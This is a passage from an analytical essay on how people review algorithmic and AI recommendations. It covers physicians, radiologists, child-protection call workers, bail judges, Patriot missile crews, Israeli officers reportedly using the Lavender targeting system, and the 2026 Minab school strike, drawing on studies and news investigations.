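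A similar test suggests that doctors can also fail to use good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model alongside their usual reference materials. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review discussing the trial, reports that physicians with the model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

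Haste does not seem to explain this, since the physicians who had the model spent an average of 519 seconds on each case. They may have doubted its answers, or asked it narrow questions about a diagnosis they already favoured. The trial's scores do not show which of these happened. A model that scores well on tidy written cases may do less well with a real patient, whose doctor has to decide which facts to write down.

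### Radiologists who discount good predictions

Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz tested underuse more directly in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but on average the AI predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

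To find out why, the researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines all the information according to the rules of probability. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated the AI as an independent source, even though its predictions came from the same image they were reading.

Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia before the X-ray, or odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray that multiplies those odds by nine, bringing them to 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI also reports 50%, based entirely on the same shadow. She has learned nothing new, so she should stay at 50%. If she treats the AI's report as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds by nine again and gets 9 to 1, or 90%. A radiologist can therefore give AI predictions too little weight in general and still give too much weight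 to one that matches her own.

The radiologists used the AI in an experiment rather than over months of work, so they had little chance to learn how accurate it was. This limitation may have made them more cautious. Discounting an unfamiliar tool is sensible at first, but it becomes harmful if doctors continue after the tool has proved reliable.

### Screening trials and unaided skill

Clinical trials measure outcomes for all patients, including those for whom the AI was right. In the MASAI trial in Sweden, Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 80,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest. In results published in 2023, AI-supported screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the usual group, and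 cut the number of readings by 44%.

Those results are consistent with the experiments with planted errors. The trial tested a whole screening process, in which the AI both marked suspicious areas and decided which images got a second reader. It did not measure how often a wrongly low score made the only reader less watchful. If some cancers were missed that way, the process caught more than enough others to make up for them.

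AI can also improve accuracy by directing attention. Technology Networks' *AI Support Improves Accuracy in Breast Cancer Screening* describes an experiment at Radboud University Medical Center in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammography cases, half of them with cancer. They detected cancer more accurately with AI, which guided their eyes towards suspicious regions. This guidance presumably does harm when the cancer is outside those regions.

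In colonoscopy, doctors use AI to spot polyps on live video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. This is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. In their own study, they examined how doctors perform when the AI is off. Four Polish clinics introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of colonoscopies without AI and 25.3% of those with it.

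A trial that began only after the AI arrived would have appeared to show a 2.9-point gain from using it, although the rate with AI was no higher than the rate had been before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in earlier trials may have come from doctors in the comparison group doing worse than they once did.

The study cannot show that AI caused the fall. The clinics performed 795 colonoscopies in the period before they introduced AI and 1,382 in the period after, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), said the heavier workload could be responsible. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. These patients were slightly younger, and older patients have more adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex,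 but other differences between the patients may matter. The fall was also largest at the two clinics with the highest initial rates, so part of it could be a return to normal after an unusually good period. Advanced adenomas are the kind most likely to become cancer, and the number found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, so it would be surprising if three months had erased their skill. They may instead have grown used to waiting for the AI's marks. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter under the same title, call such a change "skill reallocation", in which doctors get less practice at the part of the job a tool handles and turn their attention to other parts. They distinguish this from automation bias, which can occur only when there is advice to follow. They consider skill reallocation unsafe only if the hospital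 fails to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń's group called its own work hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials. Doctors elsewhere have kept their unaided detection rates steady after AI arrived.

### Why both errors occur together

Doctors don't know in advance which of a tool's suggestions are wrong, so they have to judge how far to trust each one from the image and their experience of the tool. The same doctor can trust right suggestions too little and wrong ones too much. The pathologists gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 in their final answer when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. They could partly tell good advice from bad, but they often gave good advice too little weight and still moved towards bad advice.

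Average accuracy can still rise, as it did for the students in the flight simulator, even while wrong advice misleads doctors. In a hypothetical hospital, the AI is right on 900 of 1,000 scans and wrong on 100. Doctors working alone read 740 of the 900 and 60 of the 100 correctly, for an overall accuracy of 80%. With the AI, they read 830 of the 900 and 30 of the 100 correctly, which raises overall accuracy to 86% but halves accuracy on the scans where the AI is wrong.

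AI reduced the pathologists' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But when they moved their estimates across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI, they changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Small improvements on many images can lower the average error even if a few large mistakes put patients on the wrong side of a treatment threshold.

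The AI also helps some patients while harming others. In the invented hospital, at least 30 patients receive a wrong reading because of the AI, but they can't be detected from the 86% average. To find them, the hospital would have to use biopsies or later follow-up to identify the scans the AI got wrong, then compare how doctors read those scans with and without it.

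## Public officials who overrode the algorithm

Some of the best evidence that officials can notice when software is wrong comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which sends a social worker to investigate, or to screen it out. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each report a risk score. A fault, discovered later, had distorted some of the scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to test whether the call workers followed wrong scores.

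### The hotline score and its fault

Two statistical models produce the score. One estimates the probability that the county will later remove a child from home, and the other the probability that someone will report the child again. Both use county records on child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health for everyone connected with the report. The tool converts each probability into a number from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest number that any child in the report receives from either model. If a child scores 18 or more for removal from home, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", but the worker can still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

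The fault was that some database queries wrongly returned zero. The models could therefore score a parent with several earlier reports as if there had been none. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with the scores the workers had seen. Most were the same or close, but some were far off. The study covers 11,802 reports in which the worker saw a score and had a real choice. It excludes reports that the law required the county to investigate, such as those of sexual abuse, and reports about families already under investigation.

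The workers did use the tool. Among reports that should have been labelled mandatory, the share they screened in rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it. The share of all reports screened in stayed at about 45%, probably because staffing limits how many families the county can investigate. But the workers also overrode the tool often, and more often when it was wrong.

| Reports | Share screened in |
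|---|---|
| All reports that the screen labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Reports that it labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Shown score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Shown score of 11–15, all others | about 30% |

The workers were best at catching scores that were too low. They screened in reports that should have had the mandatory label about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the shown score for removal from home was more than 12 points too low. The investigations that followed suggest these decisions were right. Among screened-in reports with a shown score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and for 15% of the others.

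They were worse at catching scores that were too high. They still screened in 57% of the reports wrongly labeled mandatory, and below the highest scores they treated reports with overestimated scores much like correctly scored ones. The need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged some overrides, and an unnecessary visit is easier to defend than a missed case of abuse. Some of these families may have needed a visit anyway, since a wrong label means only that the corrected score was below 18.

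### What the workers could see

The workers had information from the caller that the models did not use. They could also find the correct data in the county's records, even while the tool was reading zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues give no figure for the time spent on each report, but they say the workers had time to inspect the records.

The fault was unusually easy to catch because a false zero matters only for a family that has a history, and the worker could read that history on another screen. If the county's records had themselves been wrong, the tool and the worker would have had the same false information.

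The workers had also learned to screen reports before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret the records without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about the second generation of plant operators.

The tool showed only a score, without an explanation or the inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers who saw the inputs might have discovered the fault, instead of correcting its effects one family at a time. But they might also have trusted the inputs on the screen and stopped opening the records.

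Because the researchers studied past decisions, they could not separate the effects of experience, time and access to records. They also learned how a family fared only if the county investigated it. *Better Together?* (2025), a randomised trial of an algorithm in child protection, measures harm with an index of suspected maltreatment built from hospital records, which can include children whose reports a worker screened out. The trial supports the idea that well-targeted investigations reduce maltreatment. It also suggests that a simpler algorithm might help workers more than a more elaborate one, since too much information can overload them.

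### Kentucky judges and bail

In Kentucky, judges overrode a risk tool far more often, and it is much less clear that they were right. After an arrest, a judge decides, usually within minutes, whether the defendant must pay money bail to leave jail before trial. A risk score predicts whether the defendant will be rearrested or miss a court date. From June 2011, state policy required judges to consider the score and recommended against money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk.

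If judges had always followed the recommendation, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to a report from the American Constitution Society (2018). It actually rose by four points, from 63% to 67%. The median judge released 37% of them without money bail, and so overruled the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

Megan Stevenson examined more than a million Kentucky criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) and found that the state's risk assessment reform significantly changed bail decisions at first. The effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime rose along with releases, so the judges' caution had some basis. Whether it justified keeping so many people in jail depends on how one weighs those harms against the harm of detention.

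The recommendation still influenced judges, however. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases on either side of the cut-off for high risk, before and after the June 2011 reform. Judges could already see the risk level before the reform, so Albright could estimate the additional effect of the recommendation. In about 20% of cases, judges had apparently not used the risk level until the policy made them consider it. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off.

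These findings are compatible. If judges had waived money bail for 25% of lower-risk defendants and the recommendation raised that share by 40%, to 35%, they would still reject the recommendation in 65% of cases. Release rates would change even less, because many defendants who have to pay bail can afford it.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from blame. If a judge releases a man who then commits a robbery, the judge can point out that the state recommended release. Unnecessary detentions seldom come to light, because a man in jail cannot show that he would have come back to court. Judges therefore hear mostly about wrongful releases, which may help explain why the reform's effect faded.

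The kind of question probably also affects whether people defer to an algorithm. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have found automation bias mostly in diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, and algorithm aversion mostly in forecasting, where nobody can yet know the answer. The Allegheny workers were also forecasting, but the fault they corrected concerned past events, which they could look up. A Kentucky judge could not look up whether a defendant would miss court.

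### Judges elsewhere

Judges differ widely in how often they follow pretrial risk assessment tools. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* found that when a tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from a tool's recommendation often did so because they gave more weight to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge.

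*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which argues against relying on such oversight, concludes that American judges typically make decisions worse when they depart from an algorithm. But *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm, possibly because they were better at picking out what mattered in the additional information they had. The sample is small, but the explanation fits what happened in Allegheny.

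Maryland's courts provided a test much like the Allegheny fault, because people there sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied how judges responded to the errors. According to Albright, the errors changed the sentences that judges gave. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. The hotline workers, by contrast, caught mistakenly low scores more reliably than mistakenly high ones. Reviewers may be most alert to the mistakes that people in their profession fear most.

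### Advice that matches a stereotype

Reviewers can also accept or reject advice according to whom it concerns. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

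In three samples, of 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that participants did not follow the algorithm more than they followed the expert. They therefore found no automation bias, but their test looks only for extra deference to a machine. It would also find no bias in people who followed a wrong algorithm and a wrong expert equally often.

In the second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*, the tendency to adopt advice when it matches a stereotype.

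The evidence for selective adherence is weak, because it did not appear in the experiment with civil servants, the largest of the three. That experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and used a discriminatory risk algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the earlier result may have been due to chance, or civil servants may behave differently from the general public.

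Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found in *‘Just like I thought’* that Dutch officials preferred advice that confirmed their own views. This preference need not involve prejudice, and professional judgement is often right. But an official with this preference is unlikely to catch a wrong recommendation that fits what she already believes.

The evidence from courts is mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an earlier study by Albright, which found that Kentucky judges overrode low- and moderate-risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Stevenson found that the reform had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for regional trends. *Man and machine* cites Stevenson and Doleac (2024), who found that a defendant's race, age, marital status and employment all predicted whether a judge would depart from the algorithm's advice in sentencing. After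 the Allegheny hotline adopted the tool, the share of reports screened in fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children.

### What an override rate can show

An override rate combines different motives in one number. Pennsylvania introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2020, and *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges there overwhelmingly ignore it as a form of professional resistance. A judge who ignores every recommendation has a very high override rate, but that rate reflects the judge's opinion of the tool, not an assessment of particular defendants.

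Staff may also ration their overrides. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) models a caseworker who can depart from the recommended service only a limited number of times in a given period, and so saves overrides for the people they would help most. Consistent with this model, the caseworkers it studied overrode more often in favour of a service when places in it had just opened up, and used more of their overrides early in the period. A client's chance of an override can therefore depend on when she applies.

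Two offices with the same override rate can catch very different numbers of errors. If each receives 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and overrides 100, one office could catch every error while the other overrides only correct recommendations.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Overrides of wrong recommendations | 80 | 10 |
| Overrides of correct recommendations | 20 | 90 |
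| Wrong recommendations that go through | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 40 | 180 |

Without review, each office would make 100 wrong decisions. Office A's reviewers cut that to 40. Office B's reviewers choose which cases to override no better than chance and raise the total to 180.

In general, let *e* again be the error rate, *h* the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that they override. The override rate is then

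*eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Reviewers in Office A override 80% of wrong recommendations and about 2% of correct ones, while those in Office B override 10% of each. The gap between the two rates shows whether reviewers can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones. If accepting a wrong recommendation does as much harm as rejecting a correct one, review helps only when more than half of the overrides are right. Review in Office B would break even if accepting a wrong recommendation did nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

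A low override rate, like the 5% among Spanish police officers who used VioGén, can mean either that the software is good or that officers review its output in name only. Reviewers may reject too much good advice while accepting little bad advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, cadets at West Point, the US military academy, followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

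The Allegheny fault lets us estimate the gap between *h* and *f* for real officials. Workers overrode 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels and 34% of all mandatory labels. If we assume that one label in five was mistaken, they overrode about 32% of the correct ones, which leaves a gap of 11 percentage points. That gap is better than chance but well below Office A's. Some overrides of correct labels were probably good decisions, though, because the score measures only part of what workers must consider. For example, a high-risk family may not need a new investigation if a social worker visited recently.

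## Weapons approved in seconds by Patriot crews and Lavender operators

The Allegheny call workers had time to look up a family's history before they rejected a score, but soldiers who approve the use of a weapon may have a minute or less. In Iraq in 2003, US crews of the Patriot air defence system had to decide before an apparent incoming missile could hit. In Gaza, Israeli officers reportedly spent seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant. If those reports are right, the time pressure came from their own army.

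### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Patriot tracks objects by radar, classifies them by computer and shoots them down with missiles. Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found.

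The Patriot crew's radar showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight towards them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. When no reply came, they fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed.

The missing IFF reply may have seemed to confirm the symbol, but it added little because Patriot's computer had already counted it as one sign of a hostile missile. Radiologists make a similar mistake when they treat an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own.

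The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board listed the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a complete power failure would presumably have stopped the Tornado from sending unencrypted replies too.

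The computer's definition of a missile was also too broad. It covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a Tornado coming in to land matched it. The board thought the definition should have reflected the threat from Iraq.

The Register (2004) quotes a description of the American troops as inexperienced, but the Ministry of Defence said the crew were fully trained. They had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little emphasis on spotting false alarms. They were free to hold their fire, and if they had, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a missile, waiting could have killed them.

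The board also blamed "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the missile launched itself. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. The board thought that with that picture they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

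On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18C that was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes both accidents partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and IFF and to an organisational habit of defaulting to automated settings. The board's findings about the one-minute deadline and the missing equipment concern only the Tornado accident.

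Crews can also make a fatal mistake by distrusting a system. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### How Lavender reportedly marked people

The main account of Lavender is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war and had worked with AI targeting. In GIJN's *+972 and Local Call*, Abraham describes some of his sources as whistleblowers and says others speak openly because they think everything Israel did in the war was justified.

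Lavender reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Woodcock and Rehak, in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about their legal analysis of Lavender, explain that the software started with data on confirmed militants and looked for people whose data resembled theirs. The army could then choose a threshold and treat everyone above it as a potential target. Lowering the threshold would produce more targets, but the people added would resemble known militants less closely.

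Three people familiar with the system told The Washington Post in December 2024 that a person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed phone numbers and addresses. People displaced by war also change addresses often. According to Fortune (2024), the training data included some civil defence workers, which could have raised the scores of others doing similar work.

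Abraham's sources said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people and made errors in about 10% of cases. If a tenth of the names were wrong, it wrongly marked as many as 3,700 people. The 37,000 figure does not show how many people the army attacked.

The figure of 20 seconds per target comes from one anonymous officer, "B.", describing his or her usual practice. Common Dreams quotes the same officer saying that a person had to verify each target "for just a few seconds". The officers reportedly used this time mainly to confirm that the target was a man. In the first weeks of the war, they did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why Lavender had marked someone. The army often bombed marked people in their homes, usually at night with their families present, because they were easier to find there.

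Checking that a target is male can catch some mistakes, such as a woman using a militant's old phone, but it would miss a male civil defence worker listed by mistake. If a tenth of the 3,700 people wrongly listed were women, the check would remove 370 of them and leave 3,330.

### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) denies that Lavender selects targets or that its use breaks international law. In a statement last updated in October 2026, it describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference existing intelligence. The military's rules require an analyst to examine the intelligence before identifying anyone as a target, and an authorised intelligence officer to approve the identification. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, and someone must assess the expected civilian harm for each strike individually.

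In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This contradicts the Post's sources on the scores. The accounts of the review are easier to reconcile, because the IDF describes what its rules require, while the anonymous officers describe what they did early in the war. The IDF's statement includes no figures for how long analysts spend on each person or how often they reject a suggestion.

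The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people, many of them anonymously, and found that vetting a target took between three minutes and five hours. The targets came from Lavender or the Gospel, a related system used to find buildings and other sites to strike. Two people said that at the start of the war the army began requiring only one piece of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, instead of two. A soldier said that poorly trained colleagues sometimes attacked people without any confirmation, and another person said that at times the only requirement was that the target was male.

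The Post's reporting makes it unlikely that every approval took 20 seconds, but it supports the claim that some checks were minimal. The two investigations may not be fully independent, because some of the same people may have spoken to both news organisations. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites the Post's investigation in a footnote that calls the early reports of decisions in seconds "likely incorrect". The footnote goes further than the investigation, which also describes checks of only the target's sex.

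*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the IDF's systems. It concludes that the available evidence suggests the IDF used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the IDF used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

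### What the reviewers could establish

A person approving a strike faces the same three questions as the benefits officer. The first is factual: whether the object on the radar is a missile, or whether the man in the house is the man on the list. The second is whether there is authority to strike, which depends on whether the man is a lawful target. Under the rule the IDF cites, he is one if he belongs to an organised armed group or is taking a direct part in hostilities. The third is whether the strike is proportionate, which depends on whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

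| Check | Are the facts right? | Is the target lawful? | Is the civilian harm acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFF signal from a Patriot battery | A reply identifies a friend, but silence proves little | Only by ruling out a friendly aircraft | No |
| Confirming that the target is male | Catches a few mistaken identities | No | No |
| Separate human intelligence about the person | Yes, if it is reliable | Yes, if it shows current membership | No |
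| Comparing a live photo with known faces | Helps to confirm who is at home | No | May show who else is there |
| Counting phones in the area | No | No | Gives a rough estimate of how many people are present |

The Patriot crew's decision depended almost entirely on whether the object was an incoming missile. If it had been, they would have had the authority to destroy it, and there would have been nobody on board to harm. The officers using Lavender had to judge whether they had the right man, whether he was a lawful target, and whether bombing his home would kill too many other people.

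Lavender's score could not show whether someone was a lawful target, because it measured resemblance to known militants and the law requires actual membership or participation. A soldier told The Washington Post that the IDF also used facial recognition to match people in their homes with images of Hamas members. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed the people were still active members.

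The same soldier described how their unit estimated civilian harm for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings. Analysts counted the phones connected to a nearby cell tower and divided that by the district's normal population. If the result was 25% or less, the software showed a green light and the case could go to a commander. For example, if 5,000 people normally live in a district and analysts count 1,000 phones, the result is 20% and the light is green. But if another 1,000 people are there without working phones, many of them children, the true figure is 40%. A district average also cannot show whether a particular building is empty or full of displaced families.

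Even an accurate estimate of civilian deaths does not determine how many are acceptable. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, told the Post that the army accepted about 15 civilian deaths for one low-level Hamas member. The IDF says it does not make these assessments by category. If officers did apply a fixed limit, they could approve a strike without asking whether killing that particular man justified the expected deaths.

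A lawful strike can still be a bad decision because it might, for instance, alienate local people whose help the army needs. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that in British targeting a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out. Confirming that the target is male doesn't answer either adviser's question.

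A commander's final decision does not necessarily correct a weak check. Analysts could open the information behind a prediction, but a former senior official told the Post that reports to senior leaders did not show whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm. Leaders therefore could not tell which findings needed a closer look.

### Who sets the deadline

When an attack leaves no time for careful review, people have to do much of it in advance. The Patriot crew could not delay their decision, but their superiors could have given them a better chance beforehand by narrowing the computer's definition of a missile, supplying the missing codes and changing the training. Summers notes that automated air defences act within limits that people have already set. Those limits were part of the problem in the Tornado's case.

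But their deadline came partly from the computer and the army's training. No missile was coming, and the computer's mistake had created the apparent emergency. The army had also chosen to train its crews to fire early.

The evidence that Israel chose its pace is stronger. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), an opinion article in +972, cites the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth's account of a cabinet discussion held roughly 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff said the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets.

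By 10 November 2023, after 35 days of war, the army said it had struck 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day. The Post reports that the IDF turned to the Gospel when its existing targets began to run out. A former chief of staff said analysts had once produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the system produced 100 a day. These totals include buildings and other sites, so they do not show how many strikes began with Lavender.

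The army may have had enough staff to spend more than 20 seconds checking each person on Lavender's list. According to the Post, about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the unit that produced targets. If half of them had vetted names for eight hours a day, they could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 people and finished in about 31 days. At 20 seconds per person, they would have finished in less than an hour and a half. But they also had to vet targets from the Gospel, and a difficult case might have needed more than an hour.

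If the army delays a strike on a militant it has found at home, he may leave, and the army may lose the chance to prevent an attack. Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, argued to the Post that finding and striking targets faster would shorten the war and reduce casualties. But the chance that a man will leave his house does not explain why nobody could have checked beforehand whether he was a militant. The army could have left unchecked people off the list and accepted fewer strikes, whereas the Patriot crew could not delay a real missile.

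### What knowledge of AI changes

Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, published in 2024, tested how people's knowledge of AI affects whether they follow its advice on a military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as wing shape. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a correct or incorrect recommendation from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

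Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' factual knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one score. After accounting for other differences between participants, they estimated that people with the lowest scores changed their answers 20% of the time when the advice came from an AI, compared with 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. These differences are modest, and something other than knowledge of AI may explain them, because the researchers did not assign people their level of knowledge.

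Changing an answer can also be reasonable. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants identified 53% of the aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given about 50%. People who can barely do a task have good reason to consider advice. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose with their knowledge of AI, from about 50% at the lowest level to nearly 70% at the highest.

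The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of those three seconds, because the rounds with a shorter time limit also hid more of the aircraft and always came last. Participants may have followed more advice because they could see less or were tired.

*What is Human in Judgment?* compared 236 West Point cadets with members of the public of similar age and education on the same task, which gives some evidence about people with military training. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested, changing their answers 8.5% of the time when told that testing had been extensive and 4.6% when told that it was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two.

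The cadets may have resisted wrong advice better than the public because they were trained in using AI, but they were also better at identifying aircraft. In practice, they identified 77% correctly, compared with 52% for the public. They were volunteers taking a survey in a classroom and were not under fire. Seven seconds may be enough to compare the shape of a wing with a picture, but not to establish whether a man belongs to an armed group.

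The cadets' results are also a poor guide to how soldiers act when ordered to rely on a system. *What is Human in Judgment?* acknowledges that military procedures could direct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. The Patriot crew had been trained to trust the system, and Abraham's sources said the army had given officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. Even an officer who knows a great deal about AI may approve a name in seconds if the army doesn't require a longer review.

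## The Minab school strike and the false report on a Chinese ship

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, an American missile strike destroyed a primary school in the southern city of Minab. The US military's target database still listed the building as part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) base, although it had been a school for about ten years. The US military had years to check this building, whereas Israeli officers reportedly had seconds to check each name from Lavender. That spring, in the same war, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false report that an analyst had written with a chatbot, but officials found the error in time.

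### The strike and the inquiry

According to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, teachers asked parents by phone to collect their children after bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 on the morning of the strike. Some children were still waiting when several munitions hit at least five buildings in the walled compound that contained the school and the base, and the school collapsed.

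A preliminary military inquiry found that a US Tomahawk cruise missile had hit the school by mistake, according to officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026). President Trump said months later that he did not think the United States was responsible.

Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations said at least 175 people died, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and estimates the total at 157 to 168. Its count is the best documented because it rests on named people. Associated Press gives 168 as state media's total for all the dead, so the figure of 168 children may come from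 confusing the total with the number of children.

OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that the Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March and chose a general from outside Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, to conduct it. Cohen reports that the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command then held on to it. After a notable strike, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) normally reviews all the intelligence in detail, but the Pentagon did not ask for that review. One US official said the investigation was meant to replace it, but another source said the two could have gone ahead together.

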